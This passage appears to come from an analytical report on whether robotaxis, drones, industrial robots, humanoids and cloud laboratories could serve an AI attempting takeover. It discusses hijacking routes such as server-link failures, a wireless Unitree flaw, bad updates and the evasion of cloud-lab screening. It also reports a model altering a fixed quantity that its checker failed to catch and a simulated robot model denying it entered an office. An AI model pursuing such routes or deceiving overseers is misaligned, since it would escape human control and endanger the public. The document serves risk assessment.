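An industry insider quoted in 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) says the dead lights triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. Waymo says its cars treat an intersection with a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But it says some cars sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them.

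Suppose that 700 cars ask for help at the same moment, and 70 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The last car waits five minutes in the middle of a junction, and it may have to ask again at the next one. During the blackout, the cars could still reach Waymo, but it had too few people to answer them promptly.

The stoppage in Wuhan lasted longer and had a different cause. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Some stopped on the city's ring roads, and Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) describes videos showing that other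 vehicles had rear-ended a few of the cars. Police reported no injuries.

*Example: a ride that ended early*

A passenger in Wuhan felt the car hesitate soon after it set off. It turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed instructions to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and a notice that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally, and the passenger walked away.

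The Star's *Robotaxi outage caused by ‘system failure’* (2026) reports that the doors worked, but some passengers called the police because they did not want to step out into fast traffic. One waited on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

Police said only that the cause was a "system failure". 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article written 100 days later, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and automatically stopped as a precaution. This fits what the agent told the passenger, but Baidu had not published a detailed explanation by early September. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stopped for about four months. It returned in August in a few outlying districts, in one of which users could place an order but often found no car available. Other companies were affected too, because China suspended permits for driverless taxis for several months. It had restored them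 by late July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*.

Neither stoppage was an attack. If the explanation for Wuhan is right, an AI could have disrupted traffic there by breaking the cars' link to the servers, without steering any of them. The same design would make it harder for an AI to keep using the cars, since people could cut the link and the cars would stop.

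A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, could change this design by requiring driverless cars to handle communications failures without help from remote staff. Cars built to the standard should block fewer roads when the servers go down. But if someone hijacked the cars remotely, they would also keep driving for longer after the hijacker's connection was cut.

### How many drones there are

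Armies buy drones in much larger numbers than taxi companies buy cars. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, small aircraft that a pilot steers using an onboard camera, usually into a target. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of various types during 2024. Russia also launches larger, long-range attack drones. Ukraine's air force counted about 800 attack drones and decoys on one night in September 2025.

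These figures cover production and use. The stock is much smaller because most first-person-view drones fly only once. At 4.5 million a year, Ukraine would receive about 12,000 a day, and if it used them within a month of delivery, it would hold fewer than 400,000 at any time. An AI that seized them all would have a few weeks' supply unless it also controlled the factories and deliveries.

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the farm drone market, said that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. They mostly spray crops and spread fertiliser, and the largest can lift more than 50 kilograms. Delivery drones are fewer and carry less. Zipline, an American company that began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, passed 2 million deliveries in early 2026, but one aircraft can make many deliveries a day, so the total is a poor guide to the size of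 its fleet. Zipline's newer model carries less than 4 kilograms.

### How much of the flying drones do themselves

People still steer most of the small attack drones in Ukraine. Some can follow a target on their own for the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has selected it. This helps when jamming breaks the connection, but the pilot still has to find the target and decide to attack it. Long-range attack drones fly a route that a crew enters before launch.

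Civilian drones often need less attention in the air. A farm drone follows a planned path over a field while the farmer watches, and delivery drones fly themselves while one person supervises several. In September 2024, a single computer controlled 10,197 drones in a light show over Shenzhen.

The light show is good evidence that software can coordinate thousands of drones, but the organisers had planned every movement, and nobody was trying to stop the drones. Workers also had to charge them and lay them out on the ground beforehand.

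### What limits a seized drone

The most obvious limit on drones is flight time. A small battery-powered attack drone typically flies for 10 to 20 minutes, and a fully loaded farm drone may manage about 10. Camera drones without a load can stay up for half an hour or more. To watch one street day and night with drones that fly for 30 minutes, an AI would need 48 charged batteries a day. Watching 10,000 streets would take 480,000 battery changes a day, and people do most of this work now. Some camera drones can land on a docking station that recharges them automatically, so an AI with enough of these stations could avoid much of the labour. It would still need replacement batteries, propellers and motors.

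Drones with fuel engines fly much further than battery-powered ones. The Shahed type that Russia uses can carry a warhead of about 50 kilograms more than 1,000 kilometres. Each drone is used only once, and a crew has to fuel it, arm it and place it on a launcher.

Small drones have a similar problem, because somebody must bring them within range. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, although outside analysts could confirm fewer from satellite images. Volodymyr Zelensky said the preparations took more than 18 months and that each drone had its own pilot. The attack shows how much damage about a hundred cheap drones can do, but much of the work took place on the ground, where Ukraine depended on people to get the drones to the right places without being caught.

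Many military drones also have no connection to the internet. A pilot often controls them by a direct radio link, and both armies fly some through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the aircraft. Nobody can jam the cable, and an AI on a distant server could not reach the drone through it. The AI would have to get into the pilot's equipment, alter the drone's software before delivery, or act through people by giving the crew false orders.

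Civilian drones are more exposed because many connect to a phone or a mobile network and receive updates from their manufacturers. Until January 2025, for example, DJI's software stopped its drones in the United States from taking off near airports and other restricted sites unless the user unlocked them. A manufacturer with this control could probably ground many more drones with a bad update. Sending them all into the air would be harder, since most are stored switched off, with their batteries removed or flat.

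### Which aims these machines could serve

Driverless taxis could already be used to cause disruption, though on a limited scale. About a hundred stopped cars caused severe congestion in Wuhan. However, 1,200 cars spread evenly over Waymo's 330 square miles around San Francisco would be fewer than four per square mile, and most drivers could go around them. Cars under hostile control could also injure people. Disabling ordinary vehicles would probably have a larger effect. A bad update that kept 2 million cars or a city's buses from starting would stop many people from getting to work, including some of those needed to repair the damage.

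Drones are better suited than cars to lasting control because they can watch and threaten people. An army that already uses drones has the crews, workshops and factories to keep them flying. An AI with authorised access to that army's command systems could use these for as long as the people in the army obeyed. An AI that seized only the drones would run short of charged batteries within hours and of attack drones within weeks.

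These machines could contribute little to self-sufficiency. Driverless lorries could move ore and spare parts between sites, but something else would have to load them, and a drone that carries a few kilograms could not supply a power station. The vehicles also need people for upkeep. Stumpf points out that Waymo still needs workers at its depots to vacuum the cars and plug them in.

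## Industrial robots and humanoids

Driverless cars need people at the depot partly because the cars can't handle objects. Factories use about 5 million robots that can grip, weld or lift, but almost all are fixed in place. Humanoids, which have two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, could in principle work wherever people do, but only tens of thousands exist, and most are used for performances at events or for research.

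### The stock of factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, summarises the latest edition of the industry's main statistical report. It puts the number of robots operating in factories at a record 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and the federation expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The federation estimates the number in operation by assuming that each robot leaves service after 12 years.

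China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 per cent. The United States came second with about 38,500. China's total stock is about 2 million robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics plants installed 96,400 of China's new robots, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. An AI trying to become self-sufficient would need all three industries.

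### Why most of them are poor levers

A typical industrial robot is an arm with several joints and a tool at the end. It is bolted to the floor and surrounded by a fence or light beam, with a switch that stops the arm if somebody steps inside. A technician teaches the arm a path, such as a line of welds along a car door, and it repeats that path all day. Clamps hold each door in the same position, and a conveyor or a worker brings the next one.

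An AI that took control of an industrial robot arm could stop it, or change its path so that it ruined parts, damaged nearby equipment or injured someone within reach. Stopping a few hundred arms could shut a car plant, which would count as disruption. But an arm could not guard a door or repair a power line. It can reach only a few metres, and many arms have no camera to show an AI what is in front of them.

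New software could make the arms easier to redirect. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared specification that lets AI agents operate any device with a programmable interface, including robot arms. Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect a site's equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. An AI using it would usually have authorised access, because the owner would have connected the arm on purpose. However, switching a plant's welding arms to pump assembly would still require new tools, clamps and parts, and people would have to install them.

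### Warehouse robots

In July 2025 Amazon said it had installed its millionth robot and was using robots in more than 300 buildings. Many are low, wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. Amazon operates the fleet itself, and it has about 250 times as many machines as Waymo. An AI that controlled Amazon's software could probably stop a large share of the company's deliveries. It could do little else with the wheeled robots, which need smooth floors and can't grip anything.

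People still do much of the handling of goods. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch, and said it could pick and stow about three quarters of the types of items in its warehouses. Workers handled the rest, and Amazon still employed about 1.5 million people.

LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a republished release from the robotics federation, reports 2025 sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household chores. Both figures cover only the 238 suppliers in the federation's sample, so the true totals are probably higher. Consumer robots easily outnumber every other kind, but an AI that took control of a robot vacuum could do little more than spy on the household.

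### How many humanoids there are

The federation counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) sold in 2025. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Nexithon Technologies, cites a much higher estimate of about 20,000 from Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot. Size probably explains part of the gap, since Unitree's popular G1 is about 130 centimetres tall, below the federation's cutoff. The research firm Omdia credited the Chinese maker AgiBot with about 5,200 humanoids that year and Unitree with about 4,200, although Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500.

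Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ just as much:

- ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, both worldwide. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.
- Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives nearly 25,000 worldwide, from the research firm IDC.
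- The head of a Chinese industry body gave more than 40,000 for China, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest. The counters may define a humanoid differently, and an industry body has some reason to prefer a large number. Counterpoint's figures are the most useful here because they also cover individual makers and uses. 杨 (2026), in *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, lists the leading makers:

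| Maker | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | About 9,700 | 43% |
| Unitree | More than 7,000 | 31% |
| Galbot | More than 1,100 | 5% |
| UBTech | About 1,000 | 4% |
| Leju | 650 | 3% |

All five are Chinese. Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that, by Counterpoint's count, more than 38,000 humanoids had shipped that year by the end of September. Adding Zhou's 20,000 for 2025 gives about 58,000 in under two years, or one for every 86 industrial robots. American makers have produced far fewer. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, had built about 10 of its newest model by November 2026.

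### What humanoids are used for

Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown of humanoid shipments by use for the first half of 2026. Entertainment and performance took 33.6 per cent, research and the collection of training data 27 per cent, and service and guidance about 19 per cent. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent and warehousing 4.9 per cent, together about 3,900 robots.

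Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, estimates from visits to suppliers that factories account for about half of Chinese demand. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless she includes many robots that are in factories for trials or to collect data. In Counterpoint's figures for July to September, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, which does not suggest a rush into industry.

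*Example: a robot for hire*

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) describes Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou who bought a humanoid for $30,000 and rents it out for about $443 a day. Customers use it to draw crowds at exhibitions or help with a marriage proposal. At that rate, 68 days of bookings would cover the purchase price. Ai calls today's humanoids "basically oversized toys" because they cannot operate on their own.

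Industrial work is a better test of what humanoids can do than paid work, which is too loose a test because Ai's robot earns money. Zhou estimates that only a few thousand of the 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 are working, and that customers bought most of the others for entertainment.

Agility's record shows how little work an industrial deployment can involve. Its Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 plastic crates since 2024 at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility's slides list three robots there. If they worked on 500 days, they moved about 200 crates a day in total. A person moving one every 30 seconds would finish that in 100 minutes. The robots may have been idle for much of the time, so this measures their output, not their speed. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362.

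Agility has a larger order, for 1,000 robots, from a customer with ties to the company, and GXO has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 from another maker, Apptronik. Neither agreement commits the buyer unconditionally, and GXO's chief executive says GXO has not yet made a return on its humanoids.

### Price, batteries and breakdowns

The cheapest humanoids now cost less than a car. Unitree launched the G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller model at $5,900 in 2025, though the basic G1 has no working fingers. Robots for industrial work cost far more. The order for Agility's robots is worth about $300 million over three years, or $100,000 per robot per year, roughly the pay of two and a half American labourers.

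Batteries limit how much of the day a robot can work. Unitree lists the G1's battery life as about two hours per charge, so a robot running day and night would need about 12 charges a day. UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, so people don't have to do it many times a day. For an AI trying to hold territory with humanoids, that feature would be more useful than running speed.

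Much less is known about how often humanoids break. Makers of industrial arms commonly advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures, but humanoid makers rarely publish a comparable figure. Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody publishes the hours each robot works, the share of time it is available, or the share of tasks that need a person. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its robots, about as many as 31 people working full time would log in a year. Digit's accuracy at GXO is about 98 per cent while it is working, or about one mistake in 50 attempts.

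Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has given one of the more detailed accounts of their use in factory work. Its robots loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina for more than 1,250 hours. An industrial arm running day and night would reach 1,250 hours in 52 days. The company said the forearm was the part that failed most often.

Suppose that a million humanoids each work 20 hours a day. If each breaks down every 500 hours on average, they will need 40,000 repairs a day. At 50,000 hours between failures, they will need 400. An AI that planned to do without people would need to know how often humanoids fail, but without published data it is impossible to tell how close they are to either figure.

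### A flaw in Unitree's robots

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including two humanoids and two robot dogs. The flaw let an attacker within short wireless range take complete control of a robot, which could then compromise others nearby without further human help. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

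The flaw affected more than one product line because robots with very different bodies ran shared software. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, so a serious flaw at either company could affect a large share of them. The industrial robot market is less concentrated, so a weakness in one company's robot arms would not affect most factories.

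However, the researchers did not show that anyone could seize all of Unitree's robots at once. An attack that passes between nearby robots would spread through a training centre with 100 humanoids in rows but would not spread beyond a shop that owned only one. Unitree could reach far more robots by sending a software update. An AI that used either route would mostly gain control of small machines that can lift a few kilograms.

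### How well general AI models run robots

A hijacked robot's usefulness is limited by the skill of whatever controls it, so researchers have tested whether AI models built for text, images and computer code can also operate robots.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Butter-Bench in October 2025. The benchmark tests how well language models can control a robot vacuum cleaner to help deliver butter in an office. The tasks included finding a package, recognising which bag probably held the butter, noticing that a person had moved, and waiting for them to take the delivery. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks. People steering the same armless robot averaged 95 per cent, so its hardware cannot explain the gap.

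Newer models are much better at some of this work. In the first round of Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams totaling eight researchers with no robotics expertise programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use the company's Claude model. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, describe a second round in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a human team. It took 9 minutes 35 seconds in total on the four tasks that everyone completed, according to AI Beat (2026). The team with the older Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without Claude 361.

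This is strong evidence that AI can now connect to an unfamiliar robot and program it much faster than beginners can, but weaker evidence about physical skill. Benzinga reports that Opus 4.7 could position the robot to push the ball but could not control the push precisely enough to bring the ball back, which was the purpose of the exercise.

Other companies train models specifically for robots, using recordings of people performing tasks. These vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that letting such a model learn from its own practice had more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures, and that one robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

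Tasks a model has not seen are a harder test. *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics as able to do complex tasks from its training but very likely to fail at others. Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, came close to loading a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task. Coming close is progress in a laboratory, but a robot working in a power station would have to finish the job.

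General models may be overtaking specialised robotics models. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best vision-language-action models at handling objects. If these results hold up, each new general model could improve robots without any company setting out to do so.

In their own experiment, the researchers put five recent Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these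 rates don't represent everyday use. But an AI that misunderstands its robot's surroundings would struggle to carry out a long physical plan, whatever its goals.

### Hands, reliability or software

Leg movement is no longer the main problem for humanoid robots. In August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The Business Times' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) describes a race among Chinese firms to build better AI for machines that already move well.

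Most people in the industry think software limits humanoid robots more than hardware does. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese humanoids have excellent hardware but lack the intelligence for general work. Wang Xingxing, who founded Unitree, says its robots in car plants can do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for every new task. He expects a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT in two to three years at the earliest, and perhaps not for a decade.

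The same Reuters report contains evidence that software is only part of the problem. At a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, people wearing headsets guide humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and making coffee. A novice may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. The robots perform badly even though people are controlling them. The cause could be the robots' hands, the missing sense of touch that Brooks emphasises, or the trainers' handheld controllers. The centre may also reject movements that were good enough to finish the job, because it wants clean examples for training.

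The fairest way to find out why a robot fails at a task is to have a skilled human operator and an AI each attempt it with the same robot. If only the AI fails, the fault is in the software, and if both fail, it is in the robot's body or the controls. Butter-Bench made roughly this comparison for finding, carrying and waiting, and the fault was clearly in the software. A similar comparison on tasks that need fingers, using several kinds of robot hand, would help settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee.

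Narrow factory jobs are different because engineers can adapt the software to one task. Nexithon Technologies reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error, and cut the time for each seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. The open questions are how long the robot lasts and what it costs, which can't be determined from an eight-hour trial.

Control software therefore looks like the main limit on the range of jobs humanoids can do, while reliability probably matters more once a robot has a job. The importance of hands is less certain than that of software or reliability. Whether the limit is software or hardware matters for a takeover because an update can improve the software on every connected robot in a day, but better hands and tougher joints require new robots or new parts. A misaligned AI might be able to control humanoids far more skilfully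 than their makers can. It would then get much more work out of the machines already in use, but it would still have only tens of thousands of them, many without working fingers.

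## Cloud laboratories

The instruments in a cloud laboratory carry out experiments that customers order remotely through software. An AI that could place an order might get a physical result without a body or a scientist's help. Laboratory robots have an easier job than a humanoid, which has to cope with whatever it finds in a room, because engineers arrange the laboratory for them, with samples in standard plastic trays and an instrument for each step.

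### From order to result

Transcriptic, which called itself the first robotic cloud laboratory, started in Silicon Valley in 2012. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) describes its enclosed "workcells", each about the size of a parking space and containing about 20 devices. Newer laboratories use different layouts, but an order usually goes through the steps that Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, set out for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI:

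1. The customer opens an account and gives personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment.
2. The customer writes a protocol, which the laboratory's software turns into code that the machines can follow.
3. The customer posts samples to the laboratory or uses materials it keeps in stock.
4. Software gives each task an instrument and a time.
5. Robots move the samples between instruments, which mix, heat, store or measure them.
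6. The customer receives the data, often while the experiment is still running, and can often change the instructions. Sometimes the laboratory also ships the products back.

*Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes the middle steps at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company. A large screen shows each robot's tasks for the day in different colours, and a track like an oversized toy train set runs between one-armed machines in glass cases.

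Writing the protocol used to require a specialist, but this is changing. Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab powered by autonomous lab infrastructure* describes an AI agent that reads a protocol written in ordinary language, checks whether Ginkgo's machines can run it and quotes a price.

### What people still do

People receive the shipments, prepare the liquids, load the trays and clear away used materials. They also adapt equipment designed for human hands. At the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, researchers once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

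*Example: a jam after midnight*

*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes how the A-Lab runs overnight with nobody in the room. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, then logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

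Long experiments make such stoppages hard to avoid. AutoDNA, an AI-operated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, carried out 11,382 hardware operations in one demonstration, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. If each operation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, a run of that length would have about a 68 per cent chance of at least one failure. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that a few equipment failures at AutoDNA needed human help and that people also prepared its chemicals and restocked its supplies.

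A technician can do most of these jobs without knowing the experiment's purpose or approving of it. A cloud laboratory therefore still needs human labour, but it depends much less on the agreement of a scientist who understands the work.

### How many there are

Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories differ because people define the term differently. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to a podcast guest's estimate of "dozens, maybe a hundred". In early 2026 the post counted only a handful that outside scientists could hire, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Ginkgo and Strateos (formerly Transcriptic). RAND identified 15 organisations in 2025, but the post says most of them appear to run laboratories for their own use.

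Ginkgo publishes the most about its capacity. In its second-quarter results, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) said its Boston laboratory, Nebula, had more than 100 robots and was the largest of its kind in the world. That is about one robot for every 50,000 robots in the world's factories. A separate announcement from Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) covers four university laboratories and gives planned sizes for two of them. The figure for AutoDNA comes from EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026).

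| Laboratory | Published size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo's Nebula, Boston | More than 100 robots | Running and expanding |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (US government) | 97 instruments | Ginkgo has begun work |
| University of Maryland | About 11 robotic carts | Planned |
| Northwestern University | 5 robotic carts | Planned |
| AutoDNA, Shanghai | More than 20 types of instrument | Running |

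Caltech and MIT are the other two universities. Carnegie Mellon already had a cloud laboratory, which Emerald set up on its own platform. Outside the United States, Brockmann and colleagues list providers in Britain, China, Canada and Singapore.

Public money is driving much of the growth. The US National Science Foundation is spending about $400 million on a national network of cloud laboratories. That would pay for about eight laboratories the size of the Pacific Northwest laboratory, which costs $47 million.

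Commercial demand is harder to judge. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 earnings call highlights* reports that customers and staff had submitted just over 100 protocols to Nebula, about 30 of them written by scientists rather than automation engineers. Ginkgo lost $57 million on its continuing business in the second quarter. Strateos has been shifting from running its own laboratories to installing software at clients' sites.

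Some newer companies don't mainly sell access to outsiders. Sacra's *Lila versus Ginkgo Autonomous Lab Models* describes Lila, whose AI agents propose experiments in biology, chemistry and materials, run the instruments and learn from the results. Drug companies are also buying their own laboratories. Chowdhry's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* reports that Ginkgo will build one for Novo that can connect to AI agents that write protocols.

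### What GPT-5 did at Ginkgo

The most fully documented case of an AI designing its own experiments in a cloud laboratory is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo. It aimed to make a standard test protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell parts and chemicals instead of living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 trays. Of these, 29,527 mixtures and 480 trays were part of the six rounds of design, which took six months.

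The best mixture cut the cost by about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram, and produced 27 per cent more protein than the previous record. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set that record, calls the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain who did what:

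| Task | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choosing the mixtures to test | GPT-5 |
| Checking that the machines could make them | Software written by the team |
| Writing the machines' protocols | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing and loading supplies | Ginkgo staff |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring | Robots |
| Interpreting results and planning the next round | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 suggested over 20 new ingredients, and staff bought those they could find for sale. Besides loading trays, they also changed solutions that the machines dispensed badly and improved the DNA and cell extract that went into every mixture. The biggest jump in performance came in the fourth round, after staff had improved the DNA and extract and given GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper describing the previous record. Because all of this changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from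 the model.

The project is strong evidence that an AI can plan and learn from thousands of real experiments of one kind. It is weaker evidence that the AI did better than other methods would have, because the team compared its result with another laboratory's record rather than with ordinary optimisation software using the same robots. The result may also be narrow, since when staff tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, they could detect only nine of them.

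Only two of the 480 trays had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed a quantity that was supposed to stay fixed, in order to add more of other ingredients. The checking software accepted the design, and the team tightened the rule afterwards. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that an automated check can miss something its programmers did not foresee.

### Other experiments run by AI

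AutoDNA gives its agents a wider role. They search the literature, choose materials, write the code for the instruments and revise the plan as results arrive. In the long demonstration, the laboratory stored digital information in DNA and read it back without error. But in the published study, people still interpreted some of the results, and the experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals.

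AI has also coordinated work at several sites. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a common way for AI agents to operate instruments, describes a search for laser materials across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. The laboratories made and tested more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21 of the best. No laboratory in such a network needs every instrument.

The A-Lab's history is a reason to be cautious about claims of discovery. Its researchers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. The journal corrected the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Robots had carried out real experiments, but people had to interpret the results.

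Protocol writing, which Ginkgo reserved for its staff, may soon no longer need people. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) tested an AI agent that turns ordinary language into laboratory protocols, and it succeeded on the first attempt 97 per cent of the time. The three laboratories in the test were simulations, which include problems such as spilled samples and exhausted supplies only if someone programs them in. A broader review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), concludes that such work has not yet produced a general AI scientist that can work unsupervised. It cites a study in which models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work.

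### Experiments without a willing scientist

To get an experiment done, an AI would normally have to persuade or deceive a skilled person, who might ask awkward questions. A cloud laboratory could remove the need for that person. The AI might order experiments as a customer, or it might already run the laboratory for its owner, in which case its orders would look like everyday work.

Brockmann and colleagues worry mainly about states and groups that want chemical or biological weapons but lack a laboratory. They think a cloud laboratory could help with development and testing but not with the rest of a weapons programme, and that production on a military scale would very probably attract attention. Users still need practical experience to define a good experiment and see where it is likely to fail, and there are many tasks the robots can't do. Some of these limits would hold back an AI less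 than they would a person. For example, an AI would not tire of running variations, and it might learn things from the results that a novice could not.

Experiments also take time, however fast the AI thinks. GPT-5 could analyse a batch of data in minutes, but the mixtures then usually had to incubate for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. If each round took 20 hours and depended on the one before, even an AI that needed no time to think could complete only about 220 rounds in six months. It could test many more mixtures in parallel, but that helps less when it doesn't yet know what to look for. These delays are a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that a superintelligence could develop new biological machines with quick experiments.

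### Who checks the orders

A laboratory can vet its customers, screen what they order and have a person review the protocol. At present the strongest check may be that ordering takes so much work. The forum post points out that a new customer has to adapt an experiment to the machines with the help of the provider's staff, who will ask what the experiment is for. But providers want to make ordering easier. If an AI agent handles questions about compatibility and price, as Ginkgo's now can, fewer staff may talk to the customer.

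Cloud laboratories say they review every planned experiment and reject any that seem illegal or dangerous. They add that their digital records make customers easier to monitor than people working in an ordinary laboratory. In an article republished by Softnews, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, is less confident. She notes that cloud laboratories say they work only with trusted partners but are also keen to open up their market.

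The SIPRI study supports some of her doubts. Large, established companies generally understand their legal duties and the risk of weapons development, but awareness varies widely among newer firms, some of which have no system for meeting those duties. Brockmann and colleagues warn that limited screening might not stop a determined customer who could hide their identity and intentions. Export controls may apply to samples, software or data, but companies often have to judge this case by case, and a small one may not know it has to. Some providers may have improved since the study, which dates from May 2025.

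AutoDNA first tests its code in a simulation, which can catch errors such as an instruction to measure a sample before it has arrived. The simulation does not identify a dangerous experiment whose code is correct. Turner quotes the biologist Julius Lucks, who thinks AutoDNA gives people too small a role. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replies that such a laboratory would need a dedicated security plan, including steps that a person must authorise and the ability to pause an experiment.

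Those measures matter most when a laboratory has no outside customers to vet. If a drug company gives an AI control of its own laboratory, the AI has authorised access, and a check on the company's identity would find nothing wrong. The company would need someone other than the AI to approve unusual experiments and inspect incoming post.

### A short path with a narrow end

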